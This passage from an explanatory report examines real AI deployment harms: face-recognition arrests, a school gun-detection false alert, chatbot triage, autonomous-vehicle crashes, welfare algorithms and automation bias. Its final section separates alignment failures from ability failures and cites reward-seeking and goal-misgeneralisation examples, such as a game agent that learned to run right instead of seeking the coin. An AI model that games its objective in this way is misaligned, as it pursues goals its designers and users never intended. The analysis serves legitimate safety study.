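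Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber in Florida, makes a similar complaint. Police accused him of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, and he told them he had been more than 300 miles away, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. An officer's notes recorded a "93% match". According to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*, Dillon argues that this number was misleading because it measures how similar two images are. The number is easy to misread as a 93 percent chance that he was guilty.

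The most recent count, in the ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (June 2026), is 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in this way in the United States, including Dillon. That count may already be out of date, because in September *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported on a 38-year-old Jacksonville man whose arrest cost him $45,000.

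Fifteen is a small number in a country where police make millions of arrests a year, and it is tiny compared with the fraud cases. The true number is surely higher, because a defendant may never learn that police used the software, and some who do will have pleaded guilty or settled quietly. The count also can't be used to calculate an error rate, since nobody publishes how many searches American police run.

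Written policies have not been enough to prevent these arrests. In both Florence and Jacksonville Beach, police policy already treated a match as only a lead. Dillon's suit claims that Jacksonville Beach officers had no clear rules for checking a match. Detroit went further in its 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whose wrongful arrest is among the cases Raji and colleagues list. The city agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based on a face match alone. Because this was a court settlement, Williams's lawyers could ask a judge to enforce it.

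### The school gun alert

On October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice when the school district's gun-detection software flagged him. The software, Omnilert, searches pictures from the district's security cameras for guns. Staff caught the mistake within two minutes, but armed police came anyway.

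Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) reports that the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. and that by 7:06 two of the district's safety managers and a police representative had looked at the images and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23.

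In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, the students say eight officers ran at them, several with guns drawn, then made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). One officer thanked them for not running away. All four boys are Black, and they feared that a wrong move could get them killed. These details are allegations, but the false alert, the cancellation and the police response are not in dispute.

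Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated. According to the findings, reported by the Baltimore news outlet The Banner, the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag itself. He was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) adds that the object's reflections also contributed. The software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent, according to the lawsuit, and the company's own reviewers passed the alert on.

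The inspector general traced the police response to how the alert was distributed. Fifteen people received it, ten of them in the police department. Under the district's rules, its central safety staff decided whether to call the police, and principals received alerts only to keep them informed. Kenwood's principal opened the alert on a phone, paused the video and enlarged the picture. The investigators found that zooming in could make a user miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed the message only after the police had cleared the grounds.

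The district told investigators that it had trained principals before it switched the system on, but it had no attendance records to prove it. The district said at the time that Omnilert had worked as intended, and the company has also said so, arguing that the software detected a possible threat and passed it to people for review. That may be true, but the design is then open to criticism, because it sent a possible gun sighting to people who were not supposed to act on it and relied on them to notice a second message.

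The lawsuit cites the same investigation for its claim that more than 99 percent of the county's alerts were false, but Matthews shows that the figures don't quite support this. Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96 percent of what the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the district over two years, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. Some of the others involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so they weren't all errors. Still, real guns are so rare in schools that even a very good detector would produce mostly false alarms. A district that installs one should expect this and make sure a cancelled alert can't send armed officers to a child.

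The inspector general also concluded that the software had shown no bias, because it detects objects and does not factor in race. This is weak evidence, since a system can make more mistakes about one racial group without receiving race as an input. Comparing its error rates across groups would show whether it does. Allen's grandfather, speaking to The Banner, asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white, which no test of the software could answer.

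The students are asking for damages and a court order that would stop the county using such systems until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit from a student injured in a January 2025 shooting at a Nashville high school, who alleges that the software was running but failed to spot the gunman's pistol. If that is true, a more sensitive setting might have helped in Nashville, but it would also send Baltimore County more false alerts like the one about Taki Allen.

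## What has happened in hospitals and on the road?

AI systems have killed and injured people on the road, yet at least one company's driverless cars now crash far less often than human drivers do. Results in medicine also vary widely. In one experiment, chatbots made people worse at working out what was wrong with them. In a large Swedish trial, AI helped radiologists find more breast cancers with less work. People already do the job in both sectors, so we can compare the AI's performance with theirs.

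### Chatbots as a first port of call

Language models pass medical licensing exams, and millions of people ask them about their symptoms. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether asking them helps. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

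The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two scenarios. They randomly assigned some to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave a model the whole scenario directly, it named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. People without a chatbot did better, at roughly 45 percent.

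The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of the conversations. When they failed to, it was often because people had left out important symptoms. People also left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. A model typically suggested about two possible conditions, of which about a third were right, and users were poor at picking the right one. The models could also be inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

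Patients most need to know how urgently to get help, and even the models alone judged this correctly only 56.3 percent of the time. People using the models were right 44.2 percent of the time at best, about as often as people without them.

Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on exam questions about the same conditions while its users scored below 20 percent. When the researchers had language models play the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than the human participants did.

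The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and today's models are much stronger. A model that asked good follow-up questions, as a doctor does, might close much of the gap. The participants were also imagining an illness, and people who are really ill know more about their symptoms but may be too frightened to think clearly. Only a new experiment would show how current models do, because neither exams nor simulated patients predicted the first result.

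### A surgical device with a hundred reports

Surgeons use the TruDi Navigation System to see where their instruments are during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when its maker, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a copy of a Reuters investigation, says the US Food and Drug Administration had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the change, and received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards.

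The rise in reports doesn't show that the AI hurt anyone, though it looks alarming. The reports are unconfirmed, and heavier use or more publicity could explain part of the rise, as with the AI incident databases. Sinus surgery also takes place close to the eyes and brain, and it injured some patients long before it involved AI. To establish the cause, investigators would need to compare injuries per operation with and without the new software, or check the device's records of the operations that went wrong. A recall doesn't prove harm either, since a company may recall a faulty product that hasn't harmed anyone.

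The reports do justify an investigation. A rise this steep would be a strange coincidence if nothing about the device had got worse.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely take over part of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the normal procedure or to one in which software first scored each scan for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, two radiologists then read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others.

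Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent and helped them find 29 percent more cancers. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, because some small ones would never have caused trouble. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Many of these are cancers that screening missed.

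Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12 percent fall in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, so AusDoc's headline overstates the result. The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20 percent worse, and it passed that test narrowly, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The second row is firmer evidence, but the share caught goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones, and most of the increase comes from the extra cancers found. Reassuringly,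 the improvement held for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began, which are more likely to be harmless.

The trial supports the modest claim that one Swedish programme could save radiologists a lot of time without missing more cancers. Nobody could support even a claim that modest about Epic's sepsis model when hospitals installed it. The MASAI software also had a much easier task than a chatbot, because it received a complete image every time and passed its result to a specialist.

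### Six seconds in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, at 9:58 p.m., a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB (National Transportation Safety Board), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, reconstructed what the software did:

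| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
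| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car was doing about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, with plenty of time to stop. But the software discarded an object's previous positions every time it reclassified the object, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new, stationary object while she walked steadily across the road. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

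At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency but didn't brake. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had programmed a one-second delay during which the software would check the hazard or the operator would take over. The operator got no warning during that second.

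When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, hard braking could not prevent the collision. Uber had ruled out braking hard only to make a crash less severe, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had been about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact, and braking over that whole distance at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have cut its speed to roughly 17 mph. The true benefit would have been smaller, because brakes take a moment to build up force and Uber's software limited how quickly that force could build.

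The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brakes, but Uber switched them off whenever its software was driving, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other.

That left the operator to brake, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down, and she looked up a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked whether they were watching the road. An operator was a poor substitute for automatic braking because people tend to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

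Uber's fleet record gave little warning of this. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history and to brake in emergencies without the delay. It ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version and reported that the car would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than four seconds before. Uber ran this test itself, but the result suggests that the fault could have been fixed before anyone died.

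### The Cruise dragging

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing against the signal, then fled. The impact sent her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the crash from two reports that Cruise had commissioned. The taxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before the other car hit her, and its camera captured that collision. But the software hadn't accounted for a possible collision between them, and it lost track of her about two seconds before the taxi reached her. The taxi could have avoided hitting her by braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but it braked too late and hit her at 18.6 mph.

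The software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The taxi was supposed to pull out of traffic after a minor crash, and it began to do so a twentieth of a second after stopping, which left the remote monitoring staff no time to intervene. The taxi stopped again only because a wheel was slipping against the woman's body and the software detected a problem with the car's motion. Her legs were in view of one of the car's cameras throughout.

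Cruise could fairly say that a human driver started the incident and that many human drivers might also have hit the woman. It is harder to excuse the fact that the Cruise car drove on after the impact. According to one of the reports Cruise itself commissioned, an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the company had left out information when it described the crash. Cruise had also sent federal regulators a written report that omitted the dragging. It later admitted to providing a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

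### Tesla's Autopilot

Uber and Cruise chose the roads their cars drove on, while Tesla largely left this to its customers. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires a driver to stay alert. Tesla stated in its manuals that the steering feature was for controlled-access highways, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. The NTSB began urging Tesla in 2017 to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

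In 2019 a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, reached down for a phone he had dropped. His car ran through a T-junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside a parked vehicle. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Two California juries had sided with Tesla in earlier Autopilot cases.

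The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported in 2024 that foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla had by then recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings, and the agency opened a second investigation into whether the warnings worked.

The verdict and the investigations support the criticism that Tesla knew where Autopilot was meant to work and let people use it elsewhere. None of this shows that Autopilot crashes more often than an ordinary driver. Tesla publishes figures in which it crashes less often, but people use it mainly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway.

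### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash that meets the definition, regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
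| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's researchers calculated human crash rates by dividing the crashes in police records for the same areas by the miles people drove there, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since busy streets have more crashes. They also raised the human injury rate because people never report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. This adjustment is uncertain, but without it Waymo would still have had about 74 percent fewer injury crashes.

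Waymo has an obvious interest in the answer, although it publishes the underlying data and has put earlier versions through peer review. A stronger objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car is a tougher standard. Insurance claims partly address this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The comparison can't separate out sober drivers, and Waymo's own figures don't adjust for the time of day.

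The benefit also depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes, probably because even a perfect driver can't stop someone from hitting them from behind. And 271 million miles is too few to say much about deaths alone, since the US has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven.

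The crash figures leave out some dangerous driving. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus and then illegally drove past it. The company updated the software on November 17, 2025, and said it believed its cars now handled these buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December, Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles.

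But the cars kept passing buses, and by late January the Austin school district had documented 23 cases, some of them after the recall (Education Week, 2026). On November 6, 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had been adequate, and it hasn't reached a conclusion. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the date of the fix, though Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

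These incidents don't count toward Waymo's injury rate because nobody was hit. A car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still regularly do something dangerous that a learner driver would be expected to avoid.

### Do operating limits explain the better records?

An automated car's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions in which it may drive. MASAI and Waymo seem to support the lesson that AI does well when people test it and then keep it within conditions it can handle.

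The chatbot experiment is the cleanest evidence for this because it tested the same models in two settings. The models nearly always named a relevant condition when given a complete written case, but most of that advantage disappeared when members of the public supplied the information. The road cases are harder to interpret because Waymo differs from its rivals in sensors, software and experience as well as caution. There are also only a handful of them, and companies with bad results have little reason to publish them.

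Uber and Cruise don't fit the simple version of the lesson well, because both had set limits. Uber allowed its cars to drive at up to 45 mph on mapped roads, by day or night, except in heavy rain or snow. The car that killed Herzberg was on a mapped road, in dry weather, at a permitted speed. Cruise and Waymo ran driverless cars in the same city, yet Chen and Shladover (2024) found in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* that Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, although neither company's cars had driven very far by then.

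Limits like these cover the road and the weather but not what people will do there. Uber let its car onto a city road at night without preparing it for someone crossing mid-block. According to Koopman, Cruise staff dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through a collision like the one in San Francisco as an "insane hypothetical". So a limit helps only if someone has also tested how the system handles unusual events within that limit, including the moments just after a crash.

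*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that an early study covering 7.1 million miles of Waymo driving found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. Waymo has since driven nearly 40 times as far and expanded its service, and the figure is now 82 percent. This suggests that a company can widen a system's operating conditions without making it less safe, provided it checks the results as it goes.

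It may also have to narrow them again when it finds a problem. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, until the company could show that the cars would stop for school buses. The district was still asking for this in January 2026, after the recall.

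## Why do organisations deploy systems that are not ready?

Organisations often deploy AI systems too early because they keep most of the gain while other people bear most of the harm. When Uber cut its test crews from two operators to one, it saved on wages, but much of the added danger fell on other road users.

### A small model of the decision

Suppose an organisation would gain *B* from deploying a system. With probability *p* the system causes harm worth *H*, and the organisation bears a share *s* of that harm through compensation, fines and lost customers. If it counts only its own gains and losses, it will deploy when:

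*B* > *s* × *p* × *H*

Let *B* be $10 million, *p* 0.2, *H* $200 million and *s* 0.1. The expected harm is $40 million. The organisation bears only $4 million of this, so it expects to gain $6 million, while society, including the organisation, expects to lose $30 million. The figures are invented, but they show that an organisation need not be careless or misinformed to deploy such a system, because it can expect to gain even when it knows all four values.

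Stricter liability raises *s*, and with these figures deployment stops being profitable once *s* passes 25 percent. But many victims never sue, and those who do may wait years, as Michigan's benefit claimants did. Some victims can't wait that long. Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, looked at Medicare Advantage, private insurance plans for older Americans in which algorithms help decide how much care to cover. The chief operating officer of a New York hospice told them that patients with three months to live faced appeals lasting up to two and a half years. An insurer that wrongly refuses care to such a patient may never pay for the mistake.

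Regulators can raise *s* without waiting for victims to sue. The AI Now Institute reports that the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, after the chain's system persistently flagged people of colour as security risks.

The same gap discourages testing. Suppose that testing and repairs would cut *p* from 0.2 to 0.05. That would remove $30 million of expected harm, but only $3 million of it would have fallen on the organisation. If the work costs $5 million, the organisation will skip it, even though it would prevent six times that much expected harm.

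Fear of a rival makes this worse. Suppose the testing costs only $1 million but takes six months, and a rival who launches first would take $4 million of the gain. The full cost of testing is then $5 million, so the organisation again skips it. A rival can also undo the effect of liability. At *s* = 0.3 the organisation would bear $12 million of expected harm and hold back. If holding back also meant losing $5 million of existing business to the rival, it would deploy.

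Competition can also reward care, but mainly when the people at risk are the customers, such as taxi passengers who can choose a safer company. People who depend on state benefits can't take their claims to another agency.

### Buyers, budgets and announcements

The model assumes that the organisation knows *p*, but the organisation often buys the system from a vendor, who knows more about the product and wants to sell it.

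IBM promoted its Watson system as a way to transform cancer care. MD Anderson, a leading cancer hospital in Texas, spent $62 million on a Watson project and cancelled it without results. According to Raji and colleagues, the software struggled to extract reliable information about the timing of treatments, which is often scattered or muddled in doctors' notes. In another Watson project, the developers used made-up patients instead of real ones, and the system gave "unsafe and incorrect" treatment advice. Watson may have been capable of some useful, narrower tasks. One investor attributed its sales to IBM's skill at persuading people with "asymmetrically less knowledge" to pay. MD Anderson had plenty of medical knowledge and still couldn't tell in advance that its project would fail, and a county welfare office has much less chance of predicting such a failure.

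Buyers who look for evidence that a system works often find research by its vendor. The AI Now Institute gives the example of Salesforce, which sells AI agents and has publicly claimed, based on its own research, that they can cut healthcare paperwork by 30 percent. The claim may be true, but a hospital would need to see the methods, and preferably an independent trial, before relying on it.

Pressure to cut costs creates a different problem. The model treats the gain and the harm as separate sums, but when software decides how much care to fund, the money saved can be money that someone needed for care. The payer therefore has little reason to look for cases where the software underestimated someone's needs.

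In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set hours of home care for disabled people. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours a week. Her condition hadn't improved, but the algorithm gave her 32 (Lecher, 2018, *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, The Verge). Arkansas argued that the old system was open to favouritism because assessors had wide discretion, and that many people's hours had gone up under the algorithm. That's a reasonable argument for a consistent rule. But the state also decided how many hours went with each level of need, which is a political choice about spending that an algorithm can make look technical.

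Officials can also become attached to a system they have announced, because cancelling it means admitting a mistake, while continuing leaves some hope that it will improve. Indiana automated its welfare applications under a $1.4 billion contract with a group of technology companies, and denials rose by 54 percent. Raji and colleagues describe the governor as stubbornly continuing with the system. The rise doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, but it should have prompted someone to check. The evidence of failure was clearer in a face recognition pilot by New York's transport authority, which went ahead despite a reported error rate of 100 percent.

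### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho's formula for disability care shows several of these pressures at once. It set a yearly budget for each of about 3,600 adults who could have lived in institutions but chose to live at home or in the community. Some budgets fell by as much as 42 percent.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state built its budget formula. The designers started with 3,512 records, but their software could use only 733. One faulty record gave one person a budget of $24 million. State officials estimated that the formula would give too little to between 10 and 15 percent of people. They knew that it needed recalculating every year but hadn't done so, and they had never checked how many people were getting too little.

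Idaho could have tested the formula fairly cheaply. In *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017), Richard Eppink, the ACLU lawyer who brought the case, put the cost at about $50,000. He doubted that a state agency would spend that much unless lawsuits made it pay for its mistakes. In 2016 the judge ordered Idaho to pay $400,234 of the plaintiffs' legal fees, about eight times the cost of the test.

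But the lawsuit also discouraged testing. A programme manager testified that the state had always meant to test the formula regularly, but that lawyers had advised it to stop while the case was going on. Presumably the lawyers feared that bad results would help the other side. So liability can have a perverse effect that the model leaves out, by making an organisation less willing to look for faults it would have to pay for.

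Idaho once let staff reconsider the formula's budgets, and they raised 62 percent of those they reviewed. This isn't the formula's error rate, because people probably asked for reconsideration when their budgets looked too low. But the state abolished the procedure even though it had corrected many budgets.

Under the appeals process that remained, one of two managers could raise a budget if "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined the phrase, and people who lost weren't told why. A hearing officer could then send a care plan back for review but could not change a budget. People couldn't use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential, although a few points in it could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

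Eppink told Lecher that the people hearing appeals considered it "beyond my authority and my expertise" to question the formula. Eppink was the opposing lawyer, but the ruling supports his claim about their authority. An official who spotted an error could have done little more than ask someone else to reconsider.

Four years after the case began, the judge found that the formula was unreliable enough to violate people's constitutional rights, and told the state to improve it and test it regularly. According to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, as of 2024 the court had appointed a special master (an outside expert who supervises compliance) to help create a new system.

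### Why reviewers miss errors

Giving reviewers more power would help only if they could recognise a wrong result. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and found that they assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly don't have.

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. A reviewer may follow bad advice, or may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Green reports that training doesn't reliably remove the bias. His examples include London police officers who trusted a face recognition system's matches too much.

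AI errors can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had each completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their errors. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. Half the doctors got error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases, which made those doctors' diagnoses worse.

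The trial shows that 20 hours of training isn't enough to make a doctor a dependable check on a chatbot. AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, concluded that better education isn't the solution, but the trial can't show that, because every doctor in it had the training. Untrained doctors might have done even worse.

Real reviewers usually have less time to think than people in an experiment. Green told the Financial Times that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). Telling them to overrule the machine more often would not solve the problem, since they would also overrule it when it was right.

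Reviewers are also not always in a position to see an error. In Arkansas, according to a lawyer for the people who lost care, the nurses who assessed them would say, "It's not me; it's the computer." Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, nine won, mostly on procedural grounds. At a court hearing later, the lawyer asked Brant Fries, who had helped design the algorithm, to work out one woman's category by hand. After a break, the state admitted that it had been using the wrong calculation for her.

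A software company had installed a version that ignored problems related to diabetes. Fries later reported that this had disadvantaged about 19 percent of the people in the programme, though he denied that it was an error and called the choice between versions marginal. The company admitted to a separate fault in how it had coded cerebral palsy, which caused care to be miscalculated for hundreds of people. A nurse couldn't have found either problem by looking at a patient and a number of hours of care. Tech Policy Press points out that winning an individual appeal doesn't change the algorithm, so the next person has to appeal against the same error.

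### Who gets the blame

Green also objects that a human reviewer can make a bad system easier to deploy. Having a reviewer reassures the public and gives the agency and the vendor someone to blame.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the company that designed the system. After Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. The operator deserved some blame, but Uber had designed a system that depended on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving.

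In the model, a reviewer who takes the blame lowers *s*. A reviewer can also mislead the organisation about *p*. In the earlier case where *s* is 0.3, the organisation holds back because its expected cost of $12 million exceeds its $10 million gain. If it then adds a reviewer who it thinks will prevent half the harm, its estimate of that cost falls to $6 million, so it deploys. But if the reviewer prevents only a tenth of the harm, the true expected cost is $10.8 million, and deploying was a bad decision even by the organisation's own selfish standard. The public bears most of the remaining harm, which it would have avoided entirely if nobody had proposed a reviewer.

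### Where review does work

Human review can still help. In Michigan, the agency later reversed a far smaller share of the fraud findings that involved staff than of the fully automatic ones. Green also discusses Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer's risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. Staff overrode many of the scores that were wrong. They could check the scores against other information they had about each family.

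It also helps if people make their own judgement before they see the software's output. They then have to notice any disagreement and think about it. But this takes longer, and an agency that bought the software to save staff time may not want to give up that time.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried a quicker remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. One group saw only the suggestions. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, and an accuracy rating and traffic light for each case. These were based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave the second group significantly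 higher scores for diagnostic reasoning.

This is encouraging, because the warning showed doctors where to look instead of requiring them to suspect everything. But the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may find those easier to spot than mistakes language models make on their own. If all the models share a misconception, the light will be green when the advice is wrong, and a doctor who has learned to trust the light may check even less. The study also had errors in half the cases, which should keep people more alert than the occasional error on a busy ward.

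Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, similarly wants regulators to require safety checks before health insurers use software to approve, deny or shorten care, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026). Rules like these don't depend on a dying patient winning an appeal, but they would be weaker if insurers tested their own software, because insurers would have the same reasons as before to accept the results.

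## Are these failures of alignment or of ability?

Most of the harms described so far are failures of ability, in which officials or companies relied on a system that could not do its job. In a smaller number of cases, the system did its job well but had been given the wrong job. The difference matters for existential risk because better technology should fix failures of ability, but may make a system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. It also matters for the safety checks that some reformers want, since a system that predicts the wrong thing very accurately can pass them.

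### Three kinds of failure and a test

Designers sometimes give a system the wrong objective. If a hospital wants to know how ill its patients are, software that predicts how much their care will cost has the wrong objective, even if its predictions are accurate.

A system can also learn a different objective from the one its designers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions two well-known examples, both of which looked fine in training. Researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right. Software meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

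A system may also fail because it cannot do the task, whatever its objective. Uber's designers wanted their car to avoid people, but its software could not recognise Elaine Herzberg as a person crossing the road.

Specifying the wrong objective and learning the wrong one are both alignment failures, because in each case the system competently pursues something nobody intended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes effective pursuit of a bad criterion from poor execution, and treats the two as needing separate explanations.

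To help tell alignment failures from ability failures, we can ask whether the harm would shrink if the system became better at whatever it optimises. If so, the problem is ability; if the harm would stay the same or grow, the problem is the objective. This idea goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which calls an objective wrong if maximising it causes harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

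Here is how some of the earlier cases come out:

| Case | If the software got better at its own target, the harm would | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's crash in Tempe | Shrink | Ability |
| Arrests after face matches | Mostly shrink | Ability, plus careless police work |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Partly shrink | Mixed |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Partly shrink | Mixed |
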